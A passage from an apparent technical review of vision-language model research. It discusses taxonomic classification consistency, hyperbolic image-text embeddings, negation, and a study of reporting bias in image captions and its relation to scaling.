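The last row of the table shows one way they might. A guess at the species is right a quarter of the time, but guessing almost never gets a whole path right. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL 7B knows a share $k$ of the plant species and guesses the rest. Then $k+(1-k)/4=0.416$, which gives $k=0.22$. Nearly half of its correct species answers would be lucky guesses, which give no reason to expect it to get the family right too. By this rough estimate, the 24-point gap shrinks to about 5 points.

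The wrong options also make the questions unusually hard. For each image, Tan and colleagues chose the three wrong labels that SigLIP scored as most similar to it. SigLIP can therefore answer correctly only if it scores the right label above every other label at that level, so its 12.7% on animal species, half the chance level, is unsurprising. These options may also lower the scores of models that share SigLIP's mistakes, such as Qwen3-VL, whose encoder comes from SigLIP 2.

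With random wrong options, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 93.8% on plant species and 70.1% on whole paths. Luck can explain only about 2 points of that gap, so the inconsistency is real, but similar wrong options make it look worse. Among the images whose species the model got right, 58% had an error higher in the taxonomy with similar options, compared with 25% with random ones. Tan and colleagues prefer similar options because people are more likely to need help with plants that look alike.

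Other formats gave lower scores. With a separate yes-or-no question for each option, the model's whole-path score for birds fell from 43.8% to 16.2%, partly because saying "yes" to two options counted as an error. With no options, it named 22.0% of the bird species and 3.9% of the plant species, and its whole-path scores were 9.4% for birds and 0.1% for plants.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 85.2% on artefacts at the narrowest level and 16.5% on whole paths, but the artefact results are the least reliable because some questions have more than one defensible answer. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (Li, Zheng and Ling, 2026) left out the ImageNet questions for this reason. One of them, about a desktop computer, lists "machine", "electronic device" and "electronic equipment" as options, but only "machine" counts as correct.

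Free-text answers raise a different problem because they can be correct but vague, such as "conifer" for a Norway spruce. *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du et al., 2025) gives partial credit by comparing the path from the taxonomy's root to the answer with the path from the root to the correct label. Hierarchical precision is the share of the answer's path that is correct, and hierarchical recall is the share of the correct label's path that the answer covers. In one of the paper's examples, the answer "a mode of transport" for a train has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.75, because it contains no error but stops one step early.

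This changed the ranking of models. LLaVA came last on iNaturalist by exact match but had high precision, because it tended to give correct but vague answers. GPT-4 was more specific and made more errors. The models are old. The method also has to place each answer in the taxonomy before scoring it, and the best automatic procedure chose the same place as a human annotator for only 47.1% of 416 answers, though its other choices were often close. The measure scores one answer at a time, so it can't detect when a model gives contradictory answers at different levels.

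### Image encoder or language model?

Tan and colleagues attribute the errors to the language model. They trained linear probes on the image features of Qwen2.5-VL 7B after the image encoder, after the projector and at the last layer of the language model. At all three points, the probes beat the full model on both species and whole paths, and their scores hardly changed between points. The features therefore contain enough information to separate the categories. The comparison favours the probes in one respect, since they learned the category names from labelled photographs in the same collections.

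In a second test, the researchers replaced the image with the species' name and asked the language model for the family, order and so on. If the model failed only because it didn't know the taxonomy, it should do about as well with names as with images whose species it has recognised. The second column below estimates its accuracy on those images by dividing its HCA by its leaf accuracy.

| Whole path right (%), Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Given the name | Given the image, when the narrowest level was right |
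|---|---|---|
| Plants | 64.2 | 42.5 |
| Animals (iNaturalist) | 52.1 | 47.0 |
| Birds | 63.9 | 66.8 |
| Animals (ImageNet) | 68.1 | 70.0 |
| Artefacts | 35.1 | 19.3 |

The columns are close for birds and both sets of animals, which supports the researchers' explanation. Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference for plants. The language model can make basic mistakes. Given the name of a plant order, it chose both the right class and phylum only 66.0% of the time.

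The language models generally did no better before they were connected to an image encoder, so training on images didn't cause the problem. Asking the models to reason step by step changed little, and adding the full bird taxonomy to the prompt lowered HCA from about 44% to 32.5%.

Fine-tuning gives more mixed evidence. When Tan and colleagues trained the language model on text questions about plants, its whole-path score rose from 64.2% to 87.7% on text but only from 17.7% to 21.8% on images. Training with images raised the image score to 29.3%. They take these results as further support, but if missing facts were the main obstacle, supplying them as text should have helped more. The model may know a species' family and still fail to use that fact when shown a picture and asked only for the family.

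GPT-4o's results suggest the same. When given names, it got the whole taxonomic path right for 96.9% of animals and 98.8% of birds, but when given images, it did so for only about two-thirds of the animals whose species it recognised. Tan and colleagues accept that GPT-4o's language model is probably not the bottleneck and limit their conclusion to open models.

They also report that probes can recover the taxonomy almost perfectly from the language model's activations, even when the input is only a species' name. They conclude that the model encodes the hierarchy but can't express it. However, a scientific name such as *Panthera leo* begins with the genus, and the test species belonged to the same higher groups as the training species. A probe could therefore learn which family each genus belongs to even if the language model doesn't encode it.

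### Naming the species first

If a model names the right species, a program can look up the rest of the taxonomic path in a table. HCA would then equal leaf accuracy, so BioCLIP 2's HCA on plants would rise from 37.9% to 95.3%. But the lookup fails for species the table doesn't list, and if the model names the wrong species, the path will still contain at least one error.

Li and colleagues train a VLM to do something similar. They first taught Qwen2.5-VL 7B to list the whole path before answering. This raised HCA on plants from 18.0% to 57.5% but lowered it on animals from 19.9% to 4.3%, because the model had seen only plants in training and began every list with "Plantae". It also listed different paths for the same image, depending on the question. When they gave another version of the model the right species, it listed 99.5% of the paths correctly. Without being given the species, it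 listed only 79.1% correctly, even for images whose species it had named correctly.

Their system, VL-Taxon, therefore works in two stages:

1. The model reasons from the broadest level down and names the species, with no options to choose from.
2. It receives the question, the options and its own answer from the first stage, reasons down the levels again and chooses an option.

Training also has two parts. The model learns from worked examples for half of the training species, then from reinforcement learning on the other half. For each question it writes eight answers, each of which earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not (a smaller matter, the format, earns a separate reward). The training signal for an answer is

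$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answers get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely.

| | HCA, Qwen2.5-VL 72B | HCA, VL-Taxon 7B | Path right when species right, original 7B | Same, ordinary fine-tuning | Same, VL-Taxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
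| Plants | 32.8 | 63.0 | 43.6 | 64.6 | 84.8 |
| Animals | 35.7 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 72.0 |
| Birds | 66.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 | 67.2 | 85.5 |

Li and colleagues report that their 7B model beats the 72B version by over 10% on iNaturalist-2021. Averaged over plants and animals, its lead is 19 points in HCA and 13 in leaf accuracy. Much of that lead comes from plants, because they trained the small model on plants but not the large one. The large model is still ahead on birds.

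The last three columns are better evidence that the method improves consistency, because they count only images whose species the model got right. The gains reach 24 points for animals and 19 for birds, although the training data contained neither. Removing the first stage lowered HCA on plants from 63.0% to 49.6%, while removing the reasoning lowered it to 58.1%, so naming the species first seems to matter more than reasoning through the levels.

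### Learning from a biology model

*Taxonomy-Aware Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) changes the VLM's internal vectors instead, using BioCLIP 2 as a teacher during training. One loss pulls the VLM's vectors for the image towards BioCLIP 2's image vectors. A second pulls the vector for the first word of the answer towards BioCLIP 2's vector for the correct label, which may be a species, a genus or a broader group. The researchers alternate these losses with reinforcement learning, then discard BioCLIP 2 after training.

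With one training image per species, reinforcement learning alone raised Qwen3-VL 2B's HCA on plants from 6.5% to 9.2%, and adding the teacher raised it to 12.8%. Leaf accuracy rose only from 30.2% to 32.7%, so most of the benefit was at the higher levels. These are small gains on a weak model, and VL-Taxon's results come from a larger model, so the two methods can't be compared directly.

He and colleagues also tested insects from species with few or no public photographs. The score for naming the order rose from 23.3 out of 100 with reinforcement learning alone to 33.5 with the teacher, but the score for naming the family rose only from 11.5 to 12.7. For training without the teacher, the paper lists identical scores for familiar and unfamiliar species, which may be an error.

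### Why a curved space suits a tree

If every class in a taxonomy has three subclasses, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ classes ten levels below the root. On a flat plane, a circle of radius 10 has a circumference of only 63, so that many points would be crowded together. In a hyperbolic plane, which has constant negative curvature, the circumference is $2\pi\sinh r$. For $r=10$ that is about 69,000, enough to space the classes about one unit apart along the circle. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so flat space is much less cramped than this example suggests, but its volume still grows more slowly with distance than that of hyperbolic space.

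Desai, Nickel and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperbolic Image-Text Representations*, used such a space for MERU, a dual encoder trained on 12 million image-text pairs. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so no embedding can be more central than another. MERU lets broad concepts lie near the centre, where they are close to many others, and specific ones further out. It replaces cosine similarity with distance in the curved space and adds a loss for implication. Each caption $x$ has a cone pointing away from the centre, with half-angle

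$$\omega(x)=\arcsin\!\left(\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{c}\,\|x\|}\right)$$

where $c$ sets the curvature and $\|x\|$ measures how far out the caption lies. The loss penalises an image that falls outside its caption's cone. With $c=0.1$, a caption at 1.26 has a half-angle of 30 degrees and one at 3.64 has a half-angle of 10 degrees. "Animal" can therefore have a wide cone that contains the narrower cone of "dog" and all pictures of dogs.

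MERU learned this arrangement from captions, without a taxonomy. Desai and colleagues report that it is competitive with CLIP on classification and retrieval, and that it has an advantage when embeddings have few dimensions. A successor, HyCoCLIP, added phrases and image crops to the hierarchy. For example, it treats a crop showing only a cat as more general than the full picture of a cat and a dog.

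Huynh, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *ARGENT*, found that a model can lower the loss on these cones by moving broad concepts towards the centre, which widens their cones. At $c=0.1$, the half-angle formula stops working within a distance of 0.63 from the centre, and the programs then set the half-angle to 90 degrees. The cone then covers half of the space, so the loss only requires the specific concept to lie further out than the broad one. ARGENT drops the cone's width and penalises the angle directly, with a smaller penalty for a crop that is nearly identical to its full image. Another term keeps vectors from drifting too far in or out.

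ARGENT beat the best earlier hyperbolic model by 0.7 points on classification, 1.1 on retrieval and 0.8 on measures of hierarchy. The hierarchy gain was measured with a new test that treats the angle between two embeddings as a sign of implication, which may favour a model trained to reduce that angle. The older test wrongly rejected captions such as "people" when they fit an image but had been written for a different one. These gains can't be compared with VL-Taxon's because none of them reflects whether a model names whole paths correctly.

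### Negation reverses the order

Every picture of a dog is a picture of an animal, so "dog" implies "animal". Negation reverses the implication. "No animal" implies "no dog", but "no dog" doesn't imply "no animal", since the picture may show a cat. If 40 of 100 photographs show animals and 15 of those show dogs, "no animal" fits 60 photographs and "no dog" fits 85.

In a space like MERU's, "animal" should therefore lie nearer the centre than "dog", but "no dog" should lie nearer than "no animal". A model with affirmation bias gives "dog" and "no dog" almost the same vector, so it would put the negated captions in the wrong order. The cones also fit negation poorly, because a cone covers one direction and its surroundings, which is too narrow for all the pictures without a dog.

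Hierarchy matters even for methods that handle the word "no" separately. To apply "no animals", a program that checks for the negated object has to recognise a dog as an animal. A model that can recognise an anemone fish but not a vertebrate would therefore fail on "no vertebrates".

With HANCLIP, one of the retrained models tested on NegBench, Le and colleagues try to build negation into a hyperbolic space. They use only distances, not cones. The distance between "dog" and "animal" is the same in both directions, so the loss doesn't specify which implies the other. The training captions don't show that negation reverses the implication either, because their negation words leave the meaning of the original caption unchanged.

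The hyperbolic loss also contributed little to the multiple-choice results. On its own, it lowered accuracy for two of the three models in the ablation, from 38.0% to 37.2% for CLIP and from 36.2% to 35.3% for SmartCLIP, and raised it from 37.3% to 38.6% for LongCLIP. Adding the angle-based loss brought them to 40.1%, 41.6% and 43.9%. The hyperbolic loss improved retrieval for all three, but the ablation doesn't include the same loss in flat space, so the improvement may come from the training captions rather than the curvature.

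There seems to be no published test of whether a model handles the reversal correctly. Researchers could build one from any image collection with a taxonomy. For "no animal", a model should rank empty landscapes above pictures of dogs, and for "no dog", it should not give pictures of cats a lower score.

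## What captions leave out: the reporting-bias study

Researchers have blamed several of the failures above partly on captions, because people writing them seldom mention what is missing from a picture or exactly how many things it shows. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that captions lack the information a model needs to learn counting, negation, spatial relations and the order of events. On this view, collecting more captions of the same kind won't help, because people will keep omitting the same things.

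Reporting bias is the tendency to leave out what is obvious, irrelevant or laborious to state. The idea comes from research on text, where "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe" because readers already know that people breathe.

### Why people don't write "no parrots"

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that speakers follow a few unspoken maxims. They give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they have grounds for (quality), keep to the point (relevance) and avoid ambiguity (manner). Kamath and colleagues apply these maxims to captions:

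- *Negation.* A photograph of a dog and a cat contains no parrots, but saying so gives the reader nothing useful and suggests that parrots matter.
- *Counting.* "At the game today!" is a likelier caption than one that mentions 37 people standing behind a field. Counting them takes effort, and few readers care about the exact number.
- *Spatial relations.* "A cat left of a dog" gives the cat undue importance, and it is unclear whose left is meant.
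- *Order of events.* A caption for a boy throwing a ball won't add that the ball will fall afterwards, because that is obvious.

The maxims also suggest that people will use negation when an absence is surprising. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, found 892 different captions with apparent negations in Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and 282 of them were about people without shirts. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports similar uses in Dutch and German captions. For example, English, Dutch and German speakers all described a man with two prosthetic legs as having no legs.

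This pattern makes the few negated captions less useful for training. As van Miltenburg and colleagues point out, a machine could learn to associate "without a shirt" with bare chests. It would then handle the most common kind of negated caption even though it hadn't learned what "without" means.

### How rare the captions are

Kamath and colleagues searched four sets of text for words linked to each skill, such as "under" and "left of" for spatial relations. Many matches were irrelevant, as in "jeans under $25", so they checked 100 by hand for each skill in each set and reduced the totals accordingly. In LAION-2B, for example, 8.8% of captions contained a number from two to ten, but only about a fifth of the matches they checked gave a count of something visible, so they estimated that 1.7% of captions do.

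| Estimated share of texts (%) | Counting | Negation | Spatial relations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web captions) | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (captions by paid annotators) | 10.4 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 0.6 |
| Training data of Molmo | 16.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION-2B's captions.

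The figures for negation are probably too low, because the search covered only "not" and "n't". In Flickr30K, "no" and "without" occurred 512 times, and "not" and "n't" 266 times. With a longer list of words, van Miltenburg and colleagues found negation in 0.54% of COCO captions, compared with 0.2% using the shorter list. Negation is rare even with the longer list. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a smaller web collection. Many of these negations had nothing to do with the picture, as in "How to change a car battery WITHOUT losing settings".

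Even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about two million captions, and a batch of 32,768 would contain about 33 of them. But Kamath and colleagues note that people tend to add a count or a negation only after naming the main contents of the picture, so contrastive training lets the model ignore the count or negation. Their explanation therefore depends on the training method as well as the captions.

### The four tests

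To see whether models lack the skills that captions omit, Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks:

- *Spatial relations:* 412 photographs from What's Up, each showing one object on, under, left of or right of another.
- *Negation:* 800 pictures of single objects, each with four captions of the form "a photo of a chair that is not red". Three captions deny something true of the object, and only the fourth is correct.
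- *Counting:* 507 pictures from CountBench, with captions shortened to a number and a noun, such as "3 light bulbs".
- *Order of events:* 200 pictures that show the moment before or after an event.

The CLIP models in the table are OpenCLIP versions, trained on LAION.

| Accuracy (%) | Spatial relations | Negation | Counting | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 11.5 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
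| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 28.4 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 52.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.7 | 28.4 | 48.9 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 41.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 56.1 | 85.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 22.2 | 90.9 | 95.0 |
| o1 | 97.6 | 64.7 | 88.2 | 97.0 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 50.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

CLIP scores below chance on negation because it ignores "not", as it often did on NegBench. Kamath and colleagues confirmed this by also testing the attributes without the negation, and found that CLIP got the negated version right on the items where it failed to recognise the attribute.

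OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored highest on negation, at 64.7%. Newer models seem to have no published scores on this test, but Yoon and colleagues found that negation still causes errors in models from 2026.

### What "scale can't fix it" covers

Kamath and colleagues then ran the tests on 32 OpenCLIP models. The models differed in size, in the number of image-text pairs in their training set (80 million, 400 million or two billion) and in how many pairs they processed during training, counting repeats (3, 13 or 34 billion). The researchers fitted a scaling law to each test. Such laws typically have the form

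$$E(C)=a\,C^{-b}$$

where $E$ is the error rate, $C$ is the computation used in training, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. On ImageNet, the error fell steeply as computation increased. On counting it fell slowly. On negation it hardly moved from about 87%, and on spatial relations and the order of events it did not improve.

The reporting-bias study concludes that CLIP would need an intractable amount of computation to match people. Its target is zero error, which a curve of this form never reaches, but even a more modest target can require a huge amount of computation. Suppose the counting error halved with every hundredfold increase in computation (an invented rate). Reducing CLIP ViT-L/14's error from 36% to 4.5% would take three halvings, or a million times as much computation.

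The flat curve for negation is also evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that models see too few examples. If 0.1% of captions contain negation at every scale, going from 80 million pairs to two billion raises the number of negated captions from about 80,000 to two million. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports that a model needs exponentially more examples of a concept for steady gains in accuracy, so a 25-fold increase might bring only a small improvement. But there was almost no improvement, which suggests that the model learns little from each negated caption.

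The conclusion about scale applies to dual encoders trained by the same method on the same kind of caption. It doesn't rule out progress from training on many better captions, and Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the trends could change at much larger scales. They didn't fit curves for generative VLMs. In LLaVA-1.5, going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised the spatial score from 37.6% to 61.7%, while the other three scores changed by at most five points.

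In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 larger generative VLMs from the InternVL and QwenVL families, with language models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on high-resolution images. For each question and each of five model series, they averaged accuracy over all model and image sizes. The average was below 20% for 30.7% of these question-series pairs. For those pairs, going from the least to the most computation raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014, compared with 0.239 for questions of medium difficulty. The skill a question required explained 37% of the variation in the error that scaling seemed unable to remove, and the type of scene explained 8%.

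This supports the idea that increasing model size alone doesn't produce every skill. But Zhao and colleagues had no category for negation and did not examine the training data, so their results don't show that captions cause the failures. Models of every size would also appear to fail questions whose official answer is wrong.

Captions from other languages did not help either. Kamath and colleagues tested a CLIP ViT-B/32 whose training data also included translated captions. It scored 15.5% on negation, four points more than the ordinary version, but 23.3% on counting, 20 points less. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things. That could explain a lack of improvement but not the drop in counting, so the two models probably differ in other ways too.

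### Asking people for what they leave out

If people omit this information only because nobody wants it, they should include it when asked. To test this, Kamath and colleagues asked paid annotators to caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. They adapted three of these from existing datasets. In the fourth, which they wrote themselves, they requested all four kinds of information.

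| Captions with the information (%) | Counting | Negation | Spatial relations | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's instructions | 23 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5's instructions | 38 | 3 | 17 | 0 |
| Instructions from PixMo (part of Molmo's data) | 43 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| The researchers' instructions | 39 | 52 | 14 | 44 |

Captions written under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which ask for counts and positions, contained more of both. When annotators had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, the shares of captions with counts and with spatial relations roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained a negation or described the order of events.

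This is good evidence that people can describe absences and usually choose not to. It doesn't show that a model would learn from the new captions. Most of the counts were "two", partly because few of the photos showed more than two of anything.

Kamath and colleagues could not afford to build a full training set this way, so they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 13B on about 26,000 existing examples. They chose the examples so that 39% involved counting, the same share as in captions written under their instructions. This raised the counting score from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same number of LLaVA's usual examples, of which 6.9% involved counting.

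The extra counting data therefore added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 pictures, which could be due to chance. The added examples also differed from what the annotators wrote. They were direct questions from TallyQA, with 1,000 for each number from two to ten, so they included many more examples of large numbers than captions that mostly say "two".

### Does the shortage cause the failures?

The abstract of an earlier draft of the paper said that the frequency of relevant examples "predicts model performance". The final abstract omits this claim, which is too strong given the paper's own figures. Molmo's training data has a larger share of examples with counting and negation than LLaVA-1.5's, but a smaller share with spatial relations and the order of events. Yet Molmo 7B-D scored higher than LLaVA-1.5 13B on all four tests. Molmo also learned from the coordinates of objects, which the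 word search did not cover, and the two models differ in other ways. Three training sets are too few to separate these influences.

CLIP's counting score is also hard to interpret because CountBench's pictures come from LAION, so the OpenCLIP models may have seen them in training with captions that gave the right number. Shortening the captions removes exact text matches, but the models may still have seen the pictures. This overlap may explain why CLIP ViT-L/14 counted better than LLaVA-1.5, even though counting made up a larger share of LLaVA-1.5's training data. It may also explain part of the improvement with scale, since the larger LAION collections probably contain more of the test pictures.

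Results from closed models are inconclusive because their developers don't disclose the training data. GPT-4o scored above 90% on three skills and below chance on negation. A shortage of negated examples could explain this, but so could many other factors.

Frequent words in captions are not enough for a model to learn binding. Colour words are common, yet CLIP is close to chance when two objects swap colours. Captions that describe several objects at once may be scarce, and a search for single words can't detect that shortage. *DOS* (2025) reports that over 63% of captions in LAION-400M contain fewer than three noun phrases.

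An earlier experiment supports the role of frequency more directly, because it changed only the wording of the test captions. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) found that "background" appears in 0.84% of LAION-2B's captions, about four times as many as all the spatial prepositions it studied combined. Two OpenCLIP models averaged 52% at deciding which object was "behind" the other, where chance is 50%. They averaged 67% on the same photographs when the captions said "in the background" instead.

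The same study contains the strongest evidence against blaming the data alone. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on four million LAION captions that contained spatial prepositions, but the model's score on What's Up rose only from 31.0% to 33.1%. They then added false captions in which a program had replaced each preposition with its opposite. The model could not fit even this training data. It learned to rule out the other captions in the batch but not to tell the true caption from the false one.

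Two things weaken this evidence. Web captions use words like "left" inconsistently, so some of the training data may have been impossible to learn. The reported training loss was also about 5.0, while a model that gave the two remaining captions equal probability would have a loss of about 0.7 (−log ½), so the training may have gone wrong.

Other researchers put more weight on the model's design. Kang and colleagues blame the geometry of single vectors, regardless of the training data, while *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* lists scarce data, contrastive batches and single vectors as joint causes. Better data helps in some cases. Park and colleagues trained CLIP on captions with accurate negations and raised its score from 71.0% to 80.2% on a two-way test of whether objects are present. For counting, though, Paiss and colleagues got most of their improvement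 only by combining better captions with a new loss.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) suggests that the variety of training data matters more than its quantity. In controlled experiments that varied the two separately, vision models handled new combinations better when they had trained on more combinations, rather than just more images.

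Balancing how often each number appears in the training data may help less than expected. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 was better at producing numbers of objects that were common in LAION-2B's captions. They then trained small image generators on pictures of one to ten spheres, with either equally many pictures for each number or, as in LAION, more pictures for small numbers. When training data was limited, this imbalance did less harm than the complexity of the scenes, and counting was especially hard to learn. With enough data, the generators learned to count reliably.
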